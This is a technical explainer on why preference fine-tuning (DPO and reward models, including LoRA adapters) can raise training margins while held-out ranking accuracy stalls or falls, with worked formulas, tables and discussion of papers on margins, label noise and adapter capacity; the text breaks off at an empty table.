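# Memorisation and generalisation in preference fine-tuning: when training margins rise and held-out accuracy falls

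## Preference pairs, margins and what it means to generalise

Preference fine-tuning trains a language model on comparisons between responses, after pre-training on large amounts of text. A person, or sometimes another model, reads a prompt and two candidate responses and marks the better one. Developers then train the model on thousands of these judgements, hoping it will learn what people value in a response and apply that to prompts and responses nobody has compared. But the model can instead fit the particular comparisons in its training set and gain little else, or even get worse at ranking new ones. The two outcomes look much the same on the training data alone.

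### Pairs, scores and margins

A preference pair consists of a prompt $x$, a chosen response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$ (for "win" and "lose"). *On the Generalization of Preference Learning with DPO* (Im and Li, 2024) gives a small example. The prompt contains a statement about preferring safe investments and the question of whether the model would say such a thing. If the model is meant to be risk-averse, the chosen response is "Yes" and the rejected one is "No". Most pairs contain much longer text. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova, 2026) uses 57,900 pairs from one collection of conversations between people and chat models and 137,000 from another. The label is binary however long the responses are, and in many datasets it rests on one rater's opinion.

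Training on such labels requires a rule that connects scores to choices. The usual rule is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from a 1952 paper on paired comparisons. Each response gets a score $r(x,y)$, and the probability that the chosen response beats the rejected one is

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma(m), \qquad m = r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l), \qquad \sigma(m) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-m}}$$

The difference $m$ is the margin. A margin of 0 gives a probability of 50%, a margin of 1 gives 73%, and a margin of 3 gives 95%. A margin of −1 gives 27%, which means the model favours the wrong response. The formula uses only the difference, so adding the same amount to both scores does not change the probability, and a score is meaningful only relative to another score.

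A reward model is the most direct application. Developers take a language model, add a layer that outputs one number for a prompt and response, and train it to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RM}} = -\,\text{average of } \log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

over the training pairs. A pair with margin 0 costs 0.69, a pair with margin 3 costs 0.05, and a pair with margin −3 costs 3.05. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the finished reward model then supplies the reward for a second round of training, in which the language model learns to write responses that score well.

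Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip the separate reward model. They began with the objective that RLHF already uses: make the expected reward high, minus a penalty of strength $\beta$ for drifting away from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, the frozen copy of the language model from before preference training. The best possible model under that objective has a known form,

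$$\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Computing $Z(x)$ would take a sum over every possible response, which is hopeless in practice. But $Z(x)$ depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when one subtracts the score of one response from the score of another. What remains is a margin built entirely from the model's own probabilities:

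$$m_{\text{DPO}} = \beta\,\big[\Delta(y_w) - \Delta(y_l)\big], \qquad \Delta(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, and $\Delta(y)$ is the change in a response's log-probability since preference training began. The loss of direct preference optimization (DPO) is again the average of $-\log \sigma(m_{\text{DPO}})$. The model and the reference model are identical at the first step, so every pair starts with a margin of zero and a loss of 0.69.

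A reward model and a DPO model are therefore closely related. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, point out that developers can build both from the same language model, pairs and loss, so that the two differ only in how they compute the score. Memorisation is a concern for both, and the same tools can measure it.

### Full fine-tuning, LoRA and spare room

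Full fine-tuning updates every weight in the model. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the original weights and trains a small correction to them. For a weight matrix $W$ with $d_{\text{in}}$ inputs and $d_{\text{out}}$ outputs, the adapted matrix is

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r} BA$$

where $B$ has size $d_{\text{out}} \times r$, $A$ has size $r \times d_{\text{in}}$, and $\alpha$ is a fixed scaling constant. (The $r$ here is the rank of the adapter and has nothing to do with the reward.) $B$ starts at zero, so training begins from the unchanged model. The correction costs $r(d_{\text{in}} + d_{\text{out}})$ trainable parameters. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, full fine-tuning adjusts about 16.8 million numbers, and LoRA at rank 8 adjusts 65,536 of them, or 0.4%.

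LoRA's limit on trainable parameters is very loose relative to a set of binary labels. *LoRA Without Regret* (Thinking Machines Lab, September 2025) reports that Llama-3.1-8B, with adapters on all weight matrices, has about 3 million trainable parameters at rank 1 and 0.70 billion at rank 256. In *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, Tan, Du and Feng (2026) measured how much information such parameters can hold. They trained adapters on sequences of random tokens, which have no pattern to learn, so any improvement in prediction must come from storing the sequences. Adapters on a small model of 2.2 million parameters stored between 2 and 3.4 bits per trainable parameter, and rank-1 adapters on two Qwen2.5 models stored 2.0 to 2.5 bits.

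A binary label carries at most one bit, so the labels on 50,000 preference pairs carry at most 50,000 bits. A rank-1 adapter with 3 million parameters, at 2 bits each, can store about 6 million bits, or 120 times as much. Full fine-tuning of an 8-billion-parameter model adjusts thousands of times more parameters than that adapter has. Both set-ups are overparameterised for this task, meaning they have enough parameters to fit the labels even if they were assigned at random. Thinking Machines Lab used a similar count to explain why even a rank-1 adapter performed as well as full fine-tuning in reinforcement learning on maths problems, where 320,000 sampled answers supply roughly one bit each.

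The count is rough. Tan and colleagues trained the small model for up to 256,000 steps, and their readings at 16,000 steps were 14 to 34% lower. Storing random tokens is also a different task from ranking responses. A factor of 120 can absorb a lot of such error, but it shows only that the capacity exists, not that a training run uses it. Im and Li stress that developers usually stop DPO after a limited number of gradient steps, while the loss is still within a constant factor of its starting value, whereas the classical theory of overparameterised models assumes that training drives the loss almost to its minimum. Practical capacity, meaning how many arbitrary labels a set-up can fit, thus depends on the number of steps and the learning rate as well as the parameter count.

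### Fit on the training pairs and fit on new ones

The training margin is the average margin over the pairs in the training set, and training accuracy is the share of those pairs with a positive margin. Developers set some pairs aside before training to test the model on new pairs, and held-out accuracy is the share of these with a positive margin. Razin and colleagues measure generalisation by held-out accuracy, counting a tie as half. Im and Li use the error rate, which is one minus the accuracy if ties count as errors. *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (2025) applies the same definition to IPO and SLiC, two relatives of DPO. Held-out loss is the average of $-\log \sigma(m)$ over the held-out pairs.

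Accuracy depends only on the sign of each margin, while the loss also depends on its size, so the loss can change while accuracy stays the same. For example, a model might rank seven of ten held-out pairs correctly, with a margin of 1 on those seven and −1 on the other three. Its accuracy is 70% and its loss is 0.61, a little better than the 0.69 of a model that gives every pair a margin of zero. If further training multiplies every margin by three, accuracy is still 70%, but the loss rises to 0.95, much worse than that of the zero-margin model, because the three misranked pairs now add far more to it.

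Authors use "overfitting" for different things. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model with DPO for five epochs and marked the start of overfitting at the step where validation loss began to rise. That rise does not show that the model had begun to rank fewer new pairs correctly.

### Reward accuracy and ranking accuracy

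For DPO there is a further ambiguity, in the word "accuracy". Reward accuracy uses the margin $m_{\text{DPO}}$, and so measures whether the chosen response gained more probability than the rejected one relative to the reference model. Ranking accuracy, as Chen and colleagues define it, ignores the reference model and checks whether the trained model gives the chosen response at least as high a probability as the rejected one. A model can get the same pair right by one measure and wrong by the other. Here is an invented pair with log-probabilities for each whole response:

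| | Chosen | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model | −60 | −50 |
| After DPO | −58 | −53 |
| Change | +2 | −3 |

The log-probability of the chosen response rose by 2 and that of the rejected response fell by 3. With $\beta = 0.1$, the DPO margin is $0.1 \times (2 + 3) = 0.5$, which is positive, so the pair counts as correct for reward accuracy. Its loss has dropped from 0.69 to 0.47. But the model still gives the rejected response a far higher probability (a log-probability of −53, against −58 for the chosen response), so the pair counts as wrong for ranking accuracy.

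Chen and colleagues showed that if the reference model favours the rejected response by $c$ in log-probability, the trained model ranks the pair correctly if and only if its loss on that pair is at most $-\log \sigma(\beta c)$. In the example $c$ is 10 and the threshold is 0.31. With $c = 50$ the threshold would be 0.007, which is very hard to reach on one pair. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) describes the same effect by treating DPO as roughly a loss that pushes the raw difference in log-probability up to a target margin. That target is negative wherever the reference model favours the rejected response, so a model can reach a low loss and still prefer the wrong answer.

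Chen and colleagues found this effect when they tested open models from 2023 and 2024, including Llama 2 7B Chat and Zephyr 7B DPO. Most had a ranking accuracy below 60% on common preference datasets. Those models are old now, but the algebra does not depend on which models are tested.

The better measure depends on the purpose. Chen and colleagues favour ranking accuracy because users receive text sampled from the model itself, never from its ratio to a reference model, which is a fair point about deployment. For studying memorisation, reward accuracy has the advantage that every margin starts at zero, so any later margin comes from the preference training. Ranking accuracy also reflects the reference model's existing probabilities, which are generally lower for longer responses. Reward accuracy is also the direct counterpart of accuracy in a reward model, and from here on "held-out accuracy"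 for a DPO model means reward accuracy. Reward accuracy is not a substitute for win rate, which is how often a judge prefers the model's own responses to those of another model. *ECHO* (2026) documents runs in which generation collapsed while held-out ranking stayed high.

### Learning from a pair and memorising it

Training on one pair can change the margin of another, and that is the whole basis of generalisation here. Im and Li derived the effect for a simplified case in which each response is a single token and only the output layer of the model changes. The margin $\tilde r$ of a new pair then moves during training according to

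$$\frac{d\tilde r}{dt} = \frac{\beta^2}{\tau N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\, a_i\, k_i$$

The sum runs over the $N$ training pairs, and $\tau$ sets the speed. The weight $w_i$ equals $\sigma(-m_i)$, where $m_i$ is the current margin of training pair $i$, so pairs with large margins count for less. The other two factors measure the overlap between training pair $i$ and the new pair. For the responses, $a_i$ is the inner product of the two pairs' difference vectors, where each difference vector is the vector that identifies the chosen token minus the vector that identifies the rejected token. For the prompts, $k_i$ is the inner product of the model's internal representations of the two prompts. A training pair with a similar prompt raises the new margin if its preference is the same and lowers it if its preference is the opposite.

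The same equation applies to a pair in the training set, except that the sum also includes the pair's effect on itself. Both overlaps in this term are positive, so it always pushes the margin up, whether or not any other pair in the data supports the label. A held-out pair has no such term, so the change in its margin depends entirely on what it has in common with the training pairs.

Memorisation means fitting a pair correctly only because that pair was in the training set. Verhoeven and colleagues estimate it by training the same reward model many times on different subsets, then comparing predictions on a pair between the models that trained on it and those that didn't. Healthy fitting means that training fit improves while performance on held-out pairs stays the same or improves.

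Memorisation and generalisation often occur in the same run, so a gap between training and held-out accuracy does not by itself show harm. Suppose a short run reaches 75% on its training pairs and 68% on held-out pairs, and a longer run reaches 98% and 71%. The gap has grown from 7 points to 27, and the longer run has surely memorised many labels, but it also ranks new pairs more accurately. Verhoeven and colleagues say that memorisation in general need not hurt performance, and they cite earlier work in which it helped or was even necessary. Some memorisation is also hard to avoid, because a few labels will reflect mistakes or personal tastes that no general rule predicts.

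If the longer run had ended at 98% training accuracy and 63% held-out accuracy, the verdict would be different, because held-out accuracy would have fallen in absolute terms while the fit to the training pairs improved. The extra training would have made the model worse at the task it was trained for. Extra capacity can be tested in the same way. Suppose two runs start from the same language model and use the same 20,000 pairs, one with LoRA at rank 8 and the other at rank 256. The rank-8 run finishes with an average training margin of 2.5, and the rank-256 run with 6. Learning more about what people prefer would raise the margin, but so would memorising more of the 20,000 labels. The test is whether the rank-256 run correctly ranks more, about as many, or fewer of the pairs that neither run trained on.

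## Why training margins keep growing after the pairs are ranked correctly

In the LoRA comparison that closed the last section, the rank-256 run finished with an average training margin of 6 and the rank-8 run with 2.5. The logistic loss keeps falling as a margin grows, no matter how large it already is, so training keeps widening the margin between two responses long after the model has ranked them correctly. Some of the difference between the runs may come from this widening rather than from better judgement or memorisation.

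### A loss with no lowest point

For a single pair with margin $m$ the loss is

$$\ell(m) = -\log \sigma(m) = \log\big(1 + e^{-m}\big)$$

The term $e^{-m}$ is positive for every finite $m$, so the loss is the logarithm of a number greater than 1 and stays above zero. Its slope is

$$\frac{d\ell}{dm} = -\frac{e^{-m}}{1+e^{-m}} = -\sigma(-m)$$

which is negative everywhere, so a larger margin always means a smaller loss. The size of the slope, $\sigma(-m)$, is the weight $w_i$ from Im and Li's equation, and it determines how hard each pair pulls on the model. The last column of the table takes one pair in isolation, lets its margin rise at a rate equal to its weight, and gives the time it needs in arbitrary units.

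| Margin $m$ | Loss | Gradient weight $\sigma(-m)$ | Time to get there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.693 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.127 | 0.119 | 8 |
| 5 | 0.0067 | 0.0067 | 152 |
| 10 | 0.00005 | 0.00005 | 22,035 |

When the margin $m$ is large, the loss and the gradient weight are both close to $e^{-m}$. The gradient shrinks quickly as the margin grows but never reaches zero, so the margin keeps increasing, roughly with the logarithm of training time.

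The shrinking weights also change which pairs influence training most. Suppose 99 pairs have reached a margin of 5 and one is still at −1. The 99 have a combined weight of 0.66, while the remaining pair has a weight of 0.73. If that pair's margin is still negative because its label is wrong, the largest single influence on the model at this stage pushes it to fit a mistake. Im and Li's equation applies the same weights to held-out margins, so the mislabelled pair also has an outsized influence on new pairs that resemble it.

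### Separable pairs

All the margins can keep growing together if the training pairs are linearly separable. The last layer of a reward model is linear, so the score is $w \cdot h(x,y)$, where $h(x,y)$ is a feature vector and $w$ is a weight vector. The margin of pair $i$ is then $w \cdot d_i$, where $d_i$ is the feature vector of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one. The pairs are linearly separable if some $w$ makes every margin positive. Doubling that $w$ doubles every margin and lowers the loss on every pair, so no finite $w$ minimises the loss. *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) makes the same point about logistic regression, where the loss approaches zero only as the length of the weight vector goes to infinity.

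Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that gradient descent on separable data makes the weights and every training margin grow without limit, if the features are fixed and the steps are small enough. For any vector $w_*$ that separates the data, the inner product of $w_*$ with the gradient is a sum over the pairs, and each term is a negative slope times a positive margin. The sum is therefore negative, and the gradient is nonzero, at every finite $w$. But gradient descent on a smooth loss drives the gradient towards zero, so the weights must grow without limit, and every training margin grows with them.

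They also worked out where the weights go. After many steps,

$$w(t) \approx \hat{w}\,\log t$$

where $\hat{w}$ points in the maximum-margin direction, the one that makes the smallest training margin as large as possible for a weight vector of a given length. The training loss falls like $1/t$, but the direction of $w$ closes in on $\hat{w}$ only like $1/\log t$.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls the distinction between scale and direction essential here, and it matters just as much for held-out pairs. If $w$ doubles in length without changing direction, every held-out margin doubles, whether or not the pair is ranked correctly, and no ranking changes. Rankings can change only if $w$ changes direction. Late in training, the weights mostly grow in length and change direction slowly, so the training margin can rise steadily while the model ranks new pairs exactly as it did before.

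A language model is not linear during fine-tuning, because its features also change. Soudry and colleagues could extend the proof to deep networks only under restrictive conditions, such as training a single layer. For other networks, the evidence is partly empirical. *Position: Ideas Should be the Center of Machine Learning Research* (2026) cites work by Lyu and Li on small image classifiers, in which margins kept growing after training error reached zero, even when measured relative to the size of the weights. The optimiser can also affect the result. In one of Soudry and colleagues' small experiments, Adam also reached zero training error but settled on a different direction from plain gradient descent. As in the linear case, fine-tuning has no natural stopping point, but real DPO runs stop early, as Im and Li emphasise, so near-infinite margins are unlikely in practice.

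### One label counts as certainty

The other reason margins have no ceiling is in the labels. Suppose several raters judge the same pair and a share $p$ of them pick response $y_w$. The average loss over their votes is

$$-\,p\,\log\sigma(m) \;-\; (1-p)\,\log\sigma(-m)$$

and it is lowest at $m = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$. If three out of four raters agree, the best margin is 1.1, and if nine out of ten agree it is 2.2. If all of them agree, $p$ is 1 and the best margin is infinite.

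A pair with a single label always has $p = 1$, even if a quarter of all raters would have picked the other response. Chen and colleagues warn against treating one person's vote as a unanimous preference. A preference that everybody shares does imply an infinite ratio, but a single vote is just a poor estimate of how people would divide. They note that most preference datasets either use a single rater or publish only the majority's choice, so a 3–1 vote is recorded the same way as a 4–0 vote. Even with four raters per pair, they had to add 0.001 to the losing share wherever the vote was unanimous in order to calculate what a perfectly trained model would do. This effectively caps the target margin at about 6.9.

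Changing $\beta$ does not help. *Simultaneous Reward Distillation and Preference Learning* (2024) shows that with near-certain labels the reward difference in DPO tends to infinity whatever the value of $\beta$. (A loss can avoid this by aiming at a finite gap, as IPO does according to *Post-edits Are Preferences Too* (2024).)

Similar pairs can substitute for the missing raters if the model cannot tell them apart. Suppose a reward model cannot distinguish four pairs, three labelled one way and one the other. It has to give them margins of the same size, and the training loss is lowest when that margin is 1.1 in favour of the majority, as with four raters. If the model has enough capacity to distinguish the pairs, it can fit all four labels, including the odd one, and all four margins can grow without limit. Extra capacity can therefore raise the average training margin by removing a compromise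 that may have been a good estimate of people's preferences.

But that compromise is not always good. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) includes a toy model with three responses and only one adjustable number. With ten comparisons for each pair, DPO gave the best response the highest probability. When one pair got 50 comparisons and the other two got 5 each, DPO ranked the worst response above the best. If a model is too rigid, the most frequent comparisons determine how it ranks the other pairs, which is a different failure from memorisation.

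### Rankings that DPO rarely flips

Chen and colleagues tested whether DPO mainly improves the pairs that the reference model ranked incorrectly. They trained Pythia 2.8B for five epochs on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. They then sorted a random 1,000 of the training pairs by whether the reference model and the current model each ranked them correctly, using ranking accuracy rather than reward accuracy.

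At the step with the lowest validation loss, DPO had corrected the order of fewer than 10% of the training pairs that the model initially misranked. The loss had fallen steadily by then, and the margins on pairs that were ranked correctly from the start had kept growing. Ranking accuracy improved substantially only long after that step. Most of the GPT-2 and Pythia runs reached their lowest validation loss at the end of the first epoch, when the model had seen each pair about once.

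Their Theorem 4.1, the loss threshold from the last section, accounts for much of this. As before, the reference model favours the rejected response by $c$ in log-probability. If the trained model favours the chosen response by $g$, the DPO margin is simply

$$m_{\text{DPO}} = \beta\,(g + c)$$

The trained model ranks the pair correctly when $g$ is at least zero. That happens exactly when the margin is at least $\beta c$, or equivalently when the loss is at most $-\log\sigma(\beta c)$.

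With $\beta = 0.1$ and $c = 20$, the margin has to reach 2 for the pair to be ranked correctly, so the loss has to fall from 0.693 to 0.127, a drop of 82%. At a margin of 1.9, the loss is already down to 0.139 but the ranking is still wrong. If the reference model had favoured the chosen response by the same amount, $c$ would be −20 and the threshold loss would be 2.127, so the loss could triple from its starting value and the ranking would still be right. A falling DPO loss is therefore very weak evidence about ranking accuracy unless $c$ is also known.

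The gradient weight makes the problem worse. Both pairs start with a DPO margin of zero and therefore a weight of 0.5, even though the model ranks the first pair badly wrong and the second comfortably right. By the time the first pair reaches a margin of 2, its weight has dropped to 0.119, less than a quarter of its initial value, and the model has only just reached the point of giving its two responses equal probability.

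A smaller $\beta$ makes the threshold look easier to reach, but the model has to change just as much. With $\beta = 0.01$, the loss only has to fall to 0.598, but the model still has to shift the two log-probabilities by 20 relative to each other. For the same reason, margins from runs with different $\beta$ are not directly comparable. Chen and colleagues found that hard-to-learn pairs were substantially longer than easy ones, which makes sense because a response's log-probability is a sum over its tokens and small differences add up.

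### Did later work agree?

Later papers have drawn opposite lessons from this result. *FocalPO* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) accepts it and concludes that training should put less effort into difficult pairs. The method multiplies the loss on each pair by $\sigma(m)^{0.05}$. By its gradient formula, a pair with a margin of −5 keeps about 58% of its usual weight, and the weight peaks for pairs with margins near zero. On AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which a judge model compares responses, this raised the length-controlled win rate of Llama-3-Instruct 8B from 48.2% with DPO to 54.7%, and that of Mistral 7B from 20.6% to 22.5%. Putting more weight on difficult pairs instead did worse than DPO.

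Deng, Feng and Lei (2025), in *AMaPO*, argue nearly the opposite. They think DPO wastes large gradients on pairs the model already ranks correctly and gives too little to misranked ones, so they add an extra target margin to the loss on pairs that lag behind the batch average. Their method beat DPO on AlpacaEval 2 in all four set-ups they tried. With Llama-3 8B Base, for example, it scored 26.4% and DPO scored 18.2%. But AMaPO builds on SimPO, which drops the reference model and divides log-probabilities by length, and SimPO alone already reached 22.0%. The ablation results are also mixed. Removing the rule that sets the extra margin to zero for well-ranked pairs lowered the score to 22.3% on the base model but raised it from 46.1% to 48.6% on the instruct model.

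I don't think these two papers settle the matter, and they partly talk past each other.

Liu and colleagues sort pairs by the DPO margin, which is zero for every pair at the start of training, while Chen and colleagues' count is based on the model's own probabilities. Liu and colleagues did not repeat that count. Deng and colleagues instead measured final accuracy, and found that DPO models scored 65% to 82% on held-out UltraFeedback pairs, with the higher values coming from instruct models trained on their own responses. The older models scored below 60%, but on different data. The 10% figure therefore describes small or old models on one dataset, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, but the theorem holds for any model trained with the DPO loss.

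AMaPO uses "overfitting" in yet another sense, to mean large gradients on pairs the model already ranks correctly. These gradients may be inefficient, but they do not show that the model has become worse at ranking new pairs.

### Held-out loss can double while accuracy stays the same

The last section's example can be extended from ten held-out pairs to 100, with 70 ranked correctly at a margin of 1 and 30 ranked wrongly at a margin of −1. The mean margin is 0.4 and the loss is 0.61. Further training then moves the margins to 4 and −4. Accuracy is still 70%, but the mean margin has risen to 1.6 and the loss has doubled to 1.22, with 99% of it now coming from the 30 misranked pairs. The model would seem improved to someone who watched only the mean margin and much worse to someone who watched only the loss.

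Soudry and colleagues showed that in long training on separable data, if the maximum-margin direction gets even one validation example wrong, the validation loss after $t$ steps eventually grows at least in proportion to $\log t$. The loss on a badly misranked example is roughly the absolute value of its negative margin, which keeps growing, while further gains on correctly ranked examples can reduce the loss by at most a small and shrinking amount.

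They saw the same pattern in an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10. Between epoch 50 and epoch 4,000, its validation loss rose from 0.52 to 1.18 while its validation error fell from 12.4% to 8.9%. Training error had reached zero by epoch 2,000. They advise developers to use validation error rather than validation loss to decide when to stop training. The result shows that a rising validation loss is not enough to conclude that a model is getting worse. However, the experiment used a convolutional network from 2017, which is very different from a language model trained on noisy preference labels, so preference models may not improve in this phase.

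### Temperature scaling as a test

Temperature scaling is a standard correction for overconfident classifiers, and it can separate the two explanations for a rising loss. The method divides every margin $m$ by the same positive constant $T$, so that the predicted probability becomes $\sigma(m/T)$, and uses the $T$ that gives the lowest loss on a set of held-out pairs. Ideally, the loss is then measured on a second held-out set, because it tends to be too low on the pairs used to choose $T$. Dividing by a positive number doesn't change a margin's sign, so accuracy stays the same.

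The table applies this to the example above and to two other possible outcomes of the same training run. Every margin has the stated size and is either positive or negative.

| Held-out result | Accuracy | Mean margin | Loss | Best $T$ | Loss after scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before further training, margins of 1 | 70% | 0.4 | 0.61 | 1.2 | 0.61 |
| After, margins of 4 | 74% | 1.92 | 1.06 | 3.8 | 0.57 |
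| After, margins of 4 | 70% | 1.6 | 1.22 | 4.7 | 0.61 |
| After, margins of 4 | 60% | 0.8 | 1.62 | 9.9 | 0.67 |

The mean margin and the raw loss rise in all three cases, but the model gets better in the first, stays the same in the second and gets worse in the third. After scaling by a single constant, the loss falls below its old level in the first case, returns to it in the second and stays above it in the third, so only in the third has the extra training done damage that scaling cannot repair. Margin, loss and accuracy can therefore move in different directions, and win rate can diverge from them too, as Chen and colleagues found late in DPO training.

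Because real margins vary in size, the scaled loss can rise even when no ranking has changed. This happens when a model keeps its accuracy but becomes especially confident on the pairs it gets wrong. A scaled loss that stays high therefore means that something other than overall confidence has changed, and one has to check accuracy to find out whether the rankings did.

Overconfidence can matter even when it doesn't change any rankings. In RLHF the reward enters the ideal model's probabilities as $\exp(r/\beta)$, so making all the reward model's scores four times too large has the same effect as making the penalty $\beta$ four times too small. The language model will then drift further from its reference model than the developers intended. Dividing the scores by $T$ corrects this. For a DPO model, the same division changes only how we interpret the margins, not the probabilities the model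 uses to generate text.

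## How trainable capacity changes what a model can memorise

Extra trainable capacity can let a model fit labels that a more restricted update would not have fit. This changes the model's rankings, whereas multiplying all its margins by the same positive number does not. The bit count in the first section gave an upper limit on how much an adapter can memorise, and most preference datasets fall far below it, even at rank 1. How close a run gets to that limit depends on the adapter's rank, which matrices it adapts, the step size and the length of training.

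### Counting degrees of freedom

For a $d \times k$ matrix, the two LoRA factors $B$ and $A$ hold $r(d+k)$ numbers between them, but some of those numbers are redundant. For any invertible $r \times r$ matrix $M$,

$$BA = (BM)(M^{-1}A)$$

so many different pairs of factors produce the same update. $M$ has $r^2$ entries, and subtracting them leaves

$$r(d+k) - r^2 = r(d+k-r)$$

degrees of freedom. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix the numbers are:

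| Rank | Trainable parameters | Degrees of freedom | Share of the full matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8,192 | 8,191 | 0.05% |
| 16 | 131,072 | 130,816 | 0.8% |
| 64 | 524,288 | 520,192 | 3.1% |
| 256 | 2,097,152 | 2,031,616 | 12% |
| 1,024 | 8,388,608 | 7,340,032 | 44% |
| 4,096 | 33,554,432 | 16,777,216 | 100% |

At the ranks developers normally use, the correction is tiny, so the degrees of freedom grow almost in proportion to the rank. Rank 64 has about four times as many as rank 16, and the full matrix has 32 times as many as rank 64. An adapter usually covers many matrices, and its total is the sum of their degrees of freedom.

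### A limit on arbitrary labels

*Why LoRA Resists Label Noise* (Steele, 2026) uses this count to bound memorisation. If a dataset has more than $r(d+k-r)$ examples, they can be labelled in at least one way that no rank-$r$ update can fit with zero training loss. The proof compares the number of conditions on the update, at least one per example, with the $r(d+k-r)$ free numbers available to meet them. Similarly, a straight line has only two free numbers, its slope and its intercept, so it cannot be made to fit every set of three points.

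The proof assumes a single weight matrix and inputs in "general position", which rules out coincidences such as duplicates. It applies most directly when the model has to produce exact outputs. A preference label only requires a positive margin, which is a much weaker condition, and in a nonlinear model the number of parameters need not limit how many labels the model can fit. The textbook example is a classifier that outputs the sign of $\sin(wx)$. It has one parameter, yet for any number of suitably spaced points and any labelling of them, some value of $w$ reproduces the labels. Steele accepts that for classification the bound is only a qualitative guide to how hard arbitrary labels are to fit.

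A model may be unable to memorise a dataset even when the dataset is smaller than the bound. Suppose a 4,096 by 4,096 output matrix starts at zero and receives a rank-1 update, a column $b$ times a row $a$. The output for an input $x$ is $b$ multiplied by the number $a \cdot x$. If that number is positive, the model predicts the class with the largest entry of $b$, and if it is negative, the class with the smallest entry. The model can never predict a third class, so it cannot memorise three examples with three different labels, even though the update has 8,191 degrees of freedom.

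The bound is too loose to explain much about preference data on a large model. A rank-16 update to one 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has more than twice as many degrees of freedom as there are pairs in the smaller of Verhoeven and colleagues' two datasets. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model has 224 matrices that LoRA can adapt. If a low-rank adapter on such a model fails to memorise its labels, the training is probably the reason.

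The count does seem to matter on small models. Steele trained adapters on DistilBERT, a compact language model, for 50 epochs to sort AG News articles by topic after flipping a share of the labels at random. With no flipped labels, every rank from 2 to 64 reached over 99% training accuracy. With 40% flipped, ranks 32 and 64 could still approach 100%, but ranks 2 and 4 fell short of it at the higher noise rates. The study adapted DistilBERT's 12 query and value matrices, each 768 by 768. Together they give 73,536 degrees of freedom at rank 4 and 577,536 at rank 32, compared with 120,000 articles in the full AG News training set. The ability to fit flipped labels therefore changes roughly where the count would suggest, even though the theorem covers only one matrix.

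In the same experiments, Steele trained a rank-4 and a rank-16 adapter on AG News with 30% of the labels flipped, then flagged every article on which the rank-16 adapter had a much lower loss than the rank-4 adapter. This method found about 91% of the flipped labels, and about 91% of the articles it flagged had one, so the extra rank had gone largely into fitting wrong labels. The method worked less well on film reviews, and also at noise rates of 20% and 40%, for which there is only one run each. Ordinary training on all the labels and the method that detects flipped labels both reached 91.5% accuracy on test articles, so whatever the models memorised had done little visible damage.

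Steele also derives a best rank, which grows in proportion to

$$\left(\frac{n}{d\,(1+\eta)}\right)^{1/(2a+1)}$$

where $n$ is the number of examples, $\eta$ is the share of wrong labels and $a$ measures how well a low-rank update can approximate the true pattern. The formula implies a lower rank for noisier data, but not by much. With $a = 1$, the low end of the range the paper considers typical, going from no wrong labels to 40% lowers the best rank by about 11%, for example from 16 to 14. The derivation is exact only for squared loss, so this is a rough guide at best. It gives developers little reason to cut the rank drastically just because their raters disagree.

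### How much an adapter can recall

Back, Lee and colleagues (2026) treated adapters as storage and measured how much text they could recall. In *Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory*, they trained adapters of rank 2 to 1,024 on two 8-billion-parameter models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. One dataset paired invented names with phone numbers, and the other contained false statements such as "Paris is in Italy", which conflict with what the model already knows. The training text ranged from 1,000 to 20,000 tokens.

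Recall rose with rank, but with diminishing returns. At any fixed rank, recall held steady until the material passed a certain size and then fell sharply, and the drop came at smaller sizes for low ranks. Back and colleagues also divided the largest amount each adapter could hold by its number of parameters. This ratio peaked at low ranks, around rank 4, so doubling the rank beyond that point less than doubled the amount an adapter could hold.

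These adapters failed long before they reached their capacity, as defined in the first section. With Llama's vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, 20,000 tokens carry at most 340,000 bits. A rank-2 adapter on only the query and value matrices has about 850,000 parameters, which could hold 1.7 million bits at the 2 bits per parameter that Tan and colleagues measured. Exact recall is a stricter test than theirs, and their training runs were very long, but the gap still suggests that the low-rank adapters had enough capacity and that training failed to use it.

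A second experiment supports this. Back and colleagues used 64,000 tokens of phone-book entries to compare one large adapter with several small ones that had the same number of parameters in total. Each small adapter learned its own part of the phone book, and the researchers always switched on the right one at test time. The large adapter was overloaded, while the small ones stayed highly accurate. Choosing the right adapter supplies some outside information, but the number of parameters alone cannot explain the result because the totals were equal.

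Xu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *How LoRA Remembers?*, put the relationship into a formula. They measured how far the loss on a text of length $\ell$ fell after training an adapter of rank $r$, and found

$$\text{loss reduction} \approx C\, r^{a}\, \ell^{-b} + c$$

with positive constants $C$, $a$ and $b$, fitted separately for each model and type of text. The formula explained at least 98% of the variance in every setting, once they had left out runs whose final loss was already below 0.69. They then counted how many phone-book entries a model could reproduce without a single error.

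| Rank | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-8B, reweighted training |
|---|---|---|---|
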